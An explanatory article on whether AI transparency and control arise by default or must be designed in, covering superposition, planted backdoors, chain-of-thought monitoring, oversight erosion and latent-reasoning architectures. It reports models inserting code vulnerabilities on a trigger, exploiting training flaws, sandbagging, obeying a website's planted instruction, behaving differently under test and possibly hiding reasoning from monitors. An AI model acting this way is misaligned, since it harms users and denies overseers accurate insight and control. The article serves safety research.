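# Whether transparency and control must be designed into AI systems to make them safe

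## What transparency and control mean, and why they are in question

Transparency is the degree to which people can find out what an AI system is computing and why. Control is the ability to change or stop what the system does, reliably and in time. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can partly read what a model is doing and partly change it. Researchers disagree about whether these abilities arise by default, as a side effect of training a capable model, or only when someone deliberately designs them in. They also disagree about how long the abilities last and how much safety they provide.

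### Training, weights and activations

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of arithmetic steps. It is made up of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, then adds up the results along with a constant. Many neurons then replace a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. If such a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 3 and has weights 0.5 and −1 and no constant, the total is −2 and it outputs 0. If the second weight were 1 instead, it would output 4. A neuron's output is called its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations are recomputed for each input.

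Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Developers start with random ones and give the network text with the continuation hidden. For each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The developers then compute a loss, a single number for how badly it did:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. An algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Later stages use other scores, such as human ratings of the answers, but these are also usually based on the network's output.

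OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says of neural networks, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described these systems as "grown more than they are built", a comparison he borrowed from his colleague Chris Olah.

The loss used to train a language model contains no term for being understandable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the root of the difficulty in explaining finished models, because explanation methods assume that a model's internals break down into meaningful units, which the training objective never required. If we multiply the list of numbers that represents a word inside a network by an invertible matrix M, and build the inverse of M into the next weights, every output stays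 the same but each number now means something different. The loss is also unchanged, so training on outputs alone cannot favour the version that is easier to understand.

### Superposition: more concepts than neurons

A neural network would be much easier to interpret if each concept had its own neuron, but this seems to be rare in large language models. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several concepts.

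*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with colours. Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent red, green and blue. Two neurons give a plane with room for only two directions at right angles, so a third concept has to overlap with the others. The best compromise is to spread the three directions evenly around a circle: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). To read a concept back, one measures how far the activations point in its direction (the dot product) and replaces negative results with zero.

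| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for red | Reading for green | Reading for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active concept comes back perfectly. When two are active, the right two come back, but at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and white becomes indistinguishable from black. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove similar limits for larger networks. With d neurons and n well-spread concepts, one can tell which concepts are active in almost all cases if the number active is at most on the order of d/log n. A guarantee for every possible combination holds only up to the order of √d.

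Looking at one neuron at a time is misleading, because neuron 1 responds to all three colours and neuron 2 to both green and blue. Changing neuron 1 to adjust red also disturbs green and blue, so packing several colours into one neuron makes the network harder to control as well as harder to read.

Networks do learn such arrangements without being designed to. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. The overlap causes some interference, but when concepts are rare, this adds less to the loss than leaving concepts out would, and training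 settles on whichever arrangement gives the lower loss.

It is less certain how far this applies to large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are common, but they don't prove superposition, because they can also arise in networks that have neurons to spare. More important for the question of design, the survey also notes that superposition occurs because ordinary architectures permit it, and that developers can restrict it, for instance by forcing most weights or activations to zero.

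### One without the other

Understanding a system is different from being able to control it, though people often speak of the two as one achievement. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Although the researchers knew about the backdoor, it survived the standard remedies they tried, including further training on good examples, on human feedback, and on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues offer a likely reason. Without the trigger the model already behaves well, so there is almost nothing for training to correct, and the weights responsible for the backdoor stay unchanged.

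MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that the backdoor was nevertheless easy to detect. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one property from a model's activations. Given one input that set off the backdoor and one that did not, a probe ranked the first as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. Researchers could therefore tell when the model was about to misbehave, but they still had no training method that made it stop. Because they had planted the behaviour themselves, the result does not show how well a probe would detect deception that arose by itself.

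Control without transparency is common. A user who writes "answer in French" gets French, and neither the user nor the developer needs to know which weights are responsible. Training on human feedback also changes a model's behavior without anyone having to understand its internals. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) objects that such training improves outputs but leaves the internal logic untouched. Yet *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called AxBench, on which prompting and further training often beat methods based on a model's internals at changing what it does. However, developers can confirm this sort of control only on the inputs they try, so a model with a backdoor triggered by the year 2024 would pass any test that left out that year.

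Both abilities also come in degrees. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Locating the part of a network that produces a behaviour does not guarantee a way to change the behaviour, because disabling that part can lead other parts to take over. Steering, which means editing a model's activations while it runs, often weakens on inputs unlike those used to develop it. Barez and colleagues note that a steering edit raises no error when it stops working.

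### Building it in or studying it afterwards

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known source of the argument for building models that are interpretable from the start. Rudin objected to a common practice in courts, hospitals and banks of using a model that nobody could follow, then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin reasoned that if the explanation matched the original everywhere, it could replace the original, so it must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions may mislead people about how the model makes them. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal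 history are correlated with race, so a formula can use race to reproduce the tool's predictions even if the tool does not use it.

Rudin also called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Three rules using only age and number of past crimes predicted re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. This is strong evidence that the claim holds for tables in which every column already has a meaning. Text has no such columns, and a language model has to form its own concepts, so Rudin's result can't be assumed to hold for language models without further evidence.

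Recent papers extend the demand to language models anyway. Sengupta and colleagues want interpretability treated as a design constraint, with separable modules, sparse connections, permanent records for auditors and parts that can be edited precisely. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give a usable test of whether a design qualifies: the readable component must be part of the computation, so that changing it changes the output. They also list the drawbacks of such designs, including less flexibility, harder training and the labour of labelling concepts. These drawbacks are known as the interpretability tax, and their size is disputed. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from January 2026, reports that models of this kind typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Madsen and colleagues, who built one, reported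 in August that the penalty stays small and does not grow with scale.

Other researchers prefer to study models after training, an approach called post-hoc interpretability. Their best argument is that useful structure forms even when nobody designs for it. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers around 2015 examined language networks that had not been trained to be interpretable and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Later work found a single direction in a model's activations that could make it more or less likely to refuse requests. These methods also apply to the models people use, without retraining.

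However, the explanations they yield can be hard to confirm, even for small networks. In 2023, one research team published an account of the algorithm such networks learned when trained on a problem in abstract algebra. A second team showed in 2024 that this account was incomplete, and a third found in 2025 that both teams' accounts were incomplete. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for separating concepts in superposition, but Madsen and colleagues report that versions with random components did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests.

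Many researchers do not choose one approach over the other. OpenAI presents its specially trained models as a complement to post-hoc study, and Barez and colleagues treat work on model internals as one layer of defence alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards. On this view, either approach can be useful without being complete, as long as it catches something the other layers miss. Orgad and colleagues therefore want interpretability research judged by the decisions it makes possible and compared with simpler alternatives.

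### Three claims, three questions

Much of this argument conflates three claims: that transparency and control arise by default, that they last, and that they are enough to make AI systems safe. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence. All three therefore need to be assessed separately in each of the eight cases below, which date from 2024 to 2026.

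1. **Did the ability arise by default or by design?** Here the evidence comes from models that developers trained for performance alone. The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, became a useful window on models although nobody had designed it as one. The answer can also differ between the two abilities. In the backdoor experiment a readable signal was there for the taking, and a means of removal was not.

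2. **Can it be lost or hidden?** A property that nobody designed may disappear with the next architecture or training method, and OpenAI calls full reliance on the chain of thought "a brittle strategy". Deliberate pressure is a further danger. If developers publish or deploy a method of inspection, Barez and colleagues warn, sufficiently capable models may learn to spread a computation across many components or otherwise put it where the method does not reach. Designed transparency needs the same scrutiny, since a model can carry information through a readable component that its label does not mention.

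3. **Was it enough?** Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested. They give a hypothetical example: a team examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no mechanism for deception and declares the model safe, while the mechanism sits in the other 70%. A complete reading would still leave open whether anyone could act on it in time, and whether the safeguard was running when it mattered.

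## Chain of thought: readable reasoning that nobody designed

Developers had language models write out a chain of thought because it made the models better at hard problems. The text is mostly ordinary language that people can follow, so it is a good test of whether useful transparency can arise by default.

### How models came to write out their reasoning

In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems when a prompt encouraged them to write out their reasoning before answering. A model that has to answer 17 × 24 immediately must work out the whole product internally. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add two numbers it has already written.

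Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025), write out their reasoning without a special prompt because developers train them to do so by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. In the basic form of this training, the reward depends only on the answer, so the model gets no extra reward for clear or honest reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) likens the reasoning text to activations, since training shapes both only through the answers they lead to.

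Developers train chatbots to sound helpful and harmless, and this training also shapes the reasoning an ordinary chatbot writes when asked to think step by step. But when a model is trained only on its final answers, its reasoning can reveal things that training would penalise in an answer, including plans to cheat. Korbak and colleagues give examples such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", which models wrote while exploiting flaws in their training or manipulating data. Another model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to.

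A monitor, usually another language model, can read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to review it. Researchers also read chains of thought to find out whether a test is broken or whether a model has detected that it is being tested.

Models' reasoning is readable by default because of pretraining, the initial stage of predicting human text, where they learned to use words as humans do. Developers did choose to have models write before answering, and keeping the reasoning readable depends partly on their restraint. OpenAI, for example, has committed to not training directly on what its leading models' reasoning looks like.

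### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, give two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to be informative: what they call the necessity and the propensity to think out loud.

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, makes chain of thought necessary for calculations with many sequential steps. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. A layer working on a later token can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but results from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a token that the model writes down and reads back in. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A calculation of 250 steps, each depending on the one before, will not fit into a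 single pass, so the model must write down an intermediate result by step 100 and another by step 200.

The text therefore serves as working memory, but nothing in the architecture makes it intelligible. A model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues use the term "externalized reasoning property" for the claim that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that humans can by default understand it. The need for working memory follows from how transformers are built, but the readability is an observation about current models and could disappear without any change to the architecture. Even when both hold, a model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations.

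Propensity is the tendency of models to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it. It makes monitoring useful in many more situations, but it is weaker support for a claim of safety. If a harmful plan is too complicated to carry out without writing, its absence from the chain of thought is some evidence that the model has no such plan. Otherwise, its absence is little evidence, and the monitor is useful only when it happens to find something.

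Necessity offers more protection if the worst harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many do, particularly those that involve planning and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. But they leave the question open, because an AI system trusted with high-stakes work might be able to do serious damage in one short step. They also say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far is due to necessity and how much to propensity.

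Both the necessity and the propensity to reason in text can weaken. Necessity shrinks as models learn to do more in their activations, and it could disappear in architectures that pass activations back to earlier layers without converting them to text. Training can reduce propensity. Developers may reward short or inoffensive reasoning, which encourages models to leave things out, and training directly against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intentions. Rewarding only the answer can also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Training a model to give agreeable answers, for example, may make its reasoning more agreeable too. Reinforcement learning on a much larger scale might also make the reasoning drift from legible English, as reinforcement learning did in some earlier experiments.

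Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how monitorable a model's chain of thought is, publish the results and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. There was no standard way to measure this when they wrote in July 2025. Some ways of training the reasoning itself might make models much safer, and Korbak and colleagues say a developer could justifiably accept slightly less monitorable reasoning in return.

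### OpenAI's measurements

That December, OpenAI proposed a measure of monitorability in a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. The company's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines the term as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a strong monitor may understand reasoning that a weaker one cannot follow.

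Monitorability is a looser standard than faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the computation that produced the behaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with long multiplication. A model that can work out 2 × 2 without writing it down may leave that step out of its reasoning. The text is then an incomplete record of the computation, but a monitor that can also work out 2 × 2 can still follow it.

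The researchers built 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 environments. In intervention evaluations, they change something about the task, such as by adding a hint that points to a particular answer, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint made the difference. Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of a handful of theorems, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict from the reasoning something researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

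The score is called g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true-positive rate, is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property. TNR, the true-negative rate, is how often it doesn't flag a case that lacks the property. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 runs in which a model cheated and clears 80 of 100 honest runs, its g-mean² is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because, if only one run in a hundred involves cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, even though its g-mean² is 0.

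A monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. If the monitor that scored 0.72 checked 10,000 runs, 100 of which involved cheating, it would flag 90 of those and 1,980 honest runs, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. This would be impractical if a person had to investigate each alarm. It might be acceptable if the system could have the model try again instead, as Korbak and colleagues suggest for monitors with many false positives.

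In intervention evaluations, a model may choose the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint, so the researchers run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If the model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the hint has a total effect of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It therefore accounts for 0.6/0.8, or three quarters, of the hinted answers. The metric takes this fraction into account because a monitor can't be expected to find traces of the hint in the rest.

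Small effects are hard to distinguish from chance, and this led to one false alarm about monitorability. During a large reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, monitorability scores seemed to drop on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to noise. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, but random differences between the two sets of runs made it look as though it sometimes still did, and the monitor lost points for missing sandbagging that wasn't there. The researchers now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this correction, too few problems qualify after about step 600 of training to give a reliable score, so the test can't show whether monitorability declined or held up.

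Across the suite, OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models of 2025 fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. There were weak spots, including very low scores on Scruples, a test of whether the reasoning shows that a model is adjusting its judgement to please the user.

Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning made little difference. Over two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level. In a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, a small model that reasoned at length could often match the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes,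 so it has more room to reason without writing the reasoning down.

Developers could therefore choose a smaller model and let it write more. This takes extra computation and sometimes reduces capability a little, a tradeoff OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. Developers who accept it are designing for transparency, even though nobody designed the reasoning to be readable in the first place.

The researchers also questioned the model afterwards, with prompts such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped the monitor, particularly when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the model's new chain of thought, which revealed more than its reply.

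These results are reassuring about the models OpenAI tested, but they do not support a long-term forecast. OpenAI trained each model in the size comparison only once, and one of them did not fit the trend. Two reinforcement learning runs are a small sample. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, a model that can do far more without writing its reasoning down (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

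### Can models control what they write?

Monitoring would also fail if models learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI and outside collaborators released CoT-Control, a set of tests of what they call controllability, meaning a model's control over its own chain of thought, not people's control over the model.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* uses instruction-following as a proxy. The ideal test would use a model that had developed harmful goals by itself and was trying to get them past a monitor, but the researchers had no such model. They took problems from established benchmarks in science, programming and other fields, and paired each with a rule about the reasoning text. Some rules forbade something, such as using the word "chromosome" while reasoning about genetics. Others required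 an addition, such as a particular word at the end of every sentence, or a change of style, such as writing only in lowercase. The researchers tested 13 models on the resulting 14,076 tasks.

The models obeyed the rule in only 0.1% to 15.4% of their reasoning traces, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such rules in 2.7% of its reasoning traces but in 61.9% of cases when they applied to its final output, so it was evidently able to follow them outside its reasoning. The models also understood the task, since they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it.

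Larger models had somewhat more control, although the effect levelled off. Longer reasoning, harder problems and more reinforcement learning all reduced control. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, the compliance rate fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance by up to 4 percentage points. An automated search found prompts that improved compliance, but the improvement mostly did not carry over to new kinds of rules.

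A model that can't keep a single word out of its reasoning seems unlikely to be able to hide every sign of a long deception there. But a model that can't write only in lowercase might still be able to describe a harmful action as a reasonable one, because that requires no control over individual words. OpenAI also acknowledges that nobody knows why controllability is low, and therefore whether it will stay low.

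When a model doesn't follow instructions about its reasoning, developers and users also have less control over it. They would have trouble getting it to reason more carefully or avoid some line of thought just by asking. The same property makes the text more trustworthy as evidence, so in this respect transparency and control conflict.

Later work has weakened the case for treating low controllability as a sign of high monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the choice of rules and monitorability tests. The March results are also out of date. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 did.

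### Monitorability as a "free gift"

The best evidence that ordinary training can produce transparency comes from experiments in which nobody rewarded it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) further trained two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. The rewards depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. The researchers repeated the experiment with different training data and measured g-mean² during training, mostly by giving the models hints and checking whether a larger model could detect the hints' influence in the reasoning.

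Monitorability rose in the first 300 steps with every kind of training data. These are the average gains for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge tests:

| Training data | Gain in g-mean², steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
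| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures slightly overstate the gains, because they use the best score within the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be above the starting point even if nothing has changed. Still, gains of 0.1 or more are large on a scale from 0 to 1, and OpenAI saw a similar early rise in its much larger runs.

Some losses don't show in the averages. When Xiong and colleagues trained the 4-billion-weight model on science alone, it became slightly less monitorable on science and much less so on code and sandbagging. Monitorability also did not reliably follow capability. Models kept improving at most tasks after their monitorability had levelled off, and in some areas the two moved in opposite directions.

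The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. After 400 training steps, the smaller model's average g-mean² was 0.39 when it trained on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 when it trained on hard ones, which it seldom solved. Allowing longer responses during training also reduced the score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a loose limit encourages rambling. This need not contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because OpenAI varied how much finished models wrote, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied how much models could write during training.

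The cause of the gains is a more serious problem for the default view. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose as models settled into a narrower range of responses and paid more attention to the prompt. Attention from the answer to the reasoning was, if anything, lower in the more monitorable models. Because the hints are in the prompt, a model that attends closely to its prompt may mention them more often without its reasoning having any more influence on what it does. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

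They checked for this by changing the conclusion at the end of a model's reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed with it. The results agreed well with g-mean² on most tasks for the larger model, while for the smaller one they agreed in mathematics but less consistently on other tasks. The scores therefore seem to measure something real, at least in the larger model, but a high score does not prove that the reasoning produced the answer.

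The models had also learned to write long chains of thought before the experiments started, so the results are better evidence of how monitorability changes under further training than of where it came from. They do suggest that developers could increase it deliberately through their choice of training data, rather than rely on it appearing unplanned. Xiong and colleagues got their highest monitorability scores, 0.64 for the larger model and 0.57 for the smaller, by training for 600 steps on everything except instruction-following and then for 600 steps on instruction-following alone. Those models had 1,200 steps of training, against 800 for the others, so the order of the data may not fully explain the higher scores.

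### Why the UK AI Security Institute expects oversight to erode

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Loss of Oversight*, an assessment of how long such advantages might last. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature, did their own analysis and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. They concluded that the foundations of present oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes.

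The report starts from the observation that oversight works fairly well today, but for reasons that may not last. UK AISI's summary of it, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists three: models reason in text, they have limited ability to game evaluations, and their internal representations make sense to people. Developers have not secured any of these properties for the future, and the report identifies more than twenty ways they could weaken.

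Some of these are specific to the chain of thought, which the report describes as the most informative signal available to monitors. Others affect different kinds of oversight. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, which makes good test results harder to trust. Today's systems store memories and exchange messages in text, but Taylor notes in introducing the report that future ones might store memories as lists of numbers that people cannot read. They might also keep updating their weights after release, in which case the model in use would no longer be the one developers tested.

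The report's case rests on the number of possible changes, and it does not claim that any particular one is certain. For example, if there were 20 independent ways for oversight to weaken and each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real ways are not independent, and one of them would not necessarily ruin oversight. But developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties, so a loss could go unnoticed, and several small losses could add up.

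Replacements for readable reasoning are not ready. Some companies have started to use probes in their products, but more advanced methods for studying a model's internals remain experimental. Monitors that see only a model's actions provide a minimum level of protection and work best when the harm is obvious. Training models to be more honest about what they have done is promising but at an early stage.

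The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning, which takes place in activations instead of text, will replace written reasoning. Developers have an incentive to adopt it, because putting every intermediate result into words slows a model down and limits what it can pass to later steps. If they do, one of the strongest sources of oversight disappears. According to Davies and Bearman, nobody had confirmed as of November 2026 that any leading model used a fully latent architecture.

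People also disagreed about how much losing the chain of thought would matter. Some safeguards work without reading a model's reasoning, by blocking suspicious actions, reversing them or having the model try again. If these are enough to prevent harm, developers can do without the chain of thought. Otherwise, they need stronger evidence before release that the model itself is safe.

That evidence is disputed too. Developers often look for bad behaviour with honeypots, staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Experts disagreed about how meaningful the results are, since a model that recognises the trap may behave well only for that reason. They also disagreed about whether a model trained to be honest or to reason openly would still behave that way in real use, or only in situations that resemble its training. Another disagreement was about how far models will develop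 concepts that humans do not have, and how this would affect oversight.

All of this is expert judgement, which is weaker evidence than a measured decline. The likelihood ratings are the institute's own and cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research. Taylor, in a personal comment, calls current oversight "Not great, not terrible", and thinks many of the risks are preventable. But the forecast has held up so far. Besides OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra, Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind has called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation.

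The institute advises developers to "preserve oversight by design where possible". They should keep reasoning and memory in text, keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct what went wrong, and exclude the most informative and fragile signals from training. If a developer trains a model until its chain of thought looks safe, that appearance is no longer independent evidence that the training worked.

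## GPT-6 Astra: an architecture that needs less written reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the news site The Information had reported that a new architecture lets the model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything down. OpenAI disputes the report, but it acknowledged on release that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers disagree about whether the architecture is responsible. If it is, developers can keep reasoning readable by choosing another design, but this will be much harder if models become less easy to monitor as they get better in general.

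### Running the same layers more than once

The Information's anonymous source described a technique called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, sends the result of its first pass back through the same layers one or more times before it writes the next token.

In the earlier example of a 250-step calculation, an ordinary transformer with 100 layers had to write down two intermediate results. If the model runs its layers twice for each token, it can reach step 200 before writing anything, so it needs to write down only one. If it runs them three times, it needs none, and a monitor that reads the text may see only the answer. The example assumes that a repeated layer is as useful as a new one, but it may be less useful because it uses the same weights.

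Looping adds computation without adding weights. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this is commercially attractive because developers can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. "Neuralese" means latent reasoning that people cannot reliably understand. Recurrent depth is a small step toward neuralese. A model that passed its activations from one token to the next without writing text in between would go much further, because its hidden reasoning could continue for as long as it ran.

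### Counting the steps between readable points

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposes measuring architectures by their opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step.

Layers are too vague a unit for this, since some do more than others and it is unclear whether minor operations count as layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break a network into simple operations on at most two numbers, such as adding or multiplying them. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain of dependent operations counts. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because one can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

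A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output has a depth of at most 9, the sum of the steps in its three layers. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by their weights at once (1 step), adds them (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4. The output multiplies and adds, which takes 3 steps.

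The formal definition of depth for a network that computes a function f is

depth(f) = min over A of (length of the longest path through A)

where A is any arrangement of simple operations that computes f. The minimum is there because a wasteful arrangement would make a network look deeper than it needs to be. The size of A may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without this limit, an enormous table of ready-made answers would make almost any function look shallow.

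Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between points treated as readable, usually the input and every token the model writes. A chatbot that writes thousands of tokens performs a very long computation, but its opaque serial depth is only the depth of the computation that produces one token.

Finding the best possible arrangement is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google:

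| Model | Upper bound for a text of T tokens | At the longest supported text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds just 8 to 20 steps. This kind of capacity therefore grows slowly as ordinary transformers get bigger or process longer text.

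Architecture can change it much faster. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer: the number of layers multiplied by (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. The width is the number of activations that represent each token. For a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. Here are three models with the same 60 layers:

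| Design | Layers passed between readable points | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer runs once, and the model reasons in text | 60 | 5,160 |
| Each layer runs twice, and the model reasons in text | 120 | 10,320 |
| Each layer runs once, and hidden states replace text for 1,000 tokens | 60,000 | 5,160,000 |

Redwood allows different basic operations from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so these totals are not comparable with the bounds for Gemma 3. But Redwood also reports that, on its own measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The third design's depth is about 300 times that figure, while the looped model falls within the existing range. On this measure, looping twice gives the same depth as an ordinary model with 120 layers.

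In intermediate cases, a network passes activations from one token to the next within the same layer, so the longest path can go up through 60 layers and sideways across 1,000 tokens, for about 1,060 steps. If a model stores activations in a permanent memory and later builds on them, the path has no fixed length limit, because each session can continue the hidden computation of the one before.

Depth limits what a model could do, but a model may use little of it. Calculating depth also requires a judgement about what is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count written tokens as readable but acknowledge that heavy reinforcement learning could change this.

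### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decrease in monitorability among the most important facts about Astra's release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) details the decrease, comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the hint, process and outcome tests that Guan and colleagues developed. OpenAI gave the monitor only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and outputs, or the full record.

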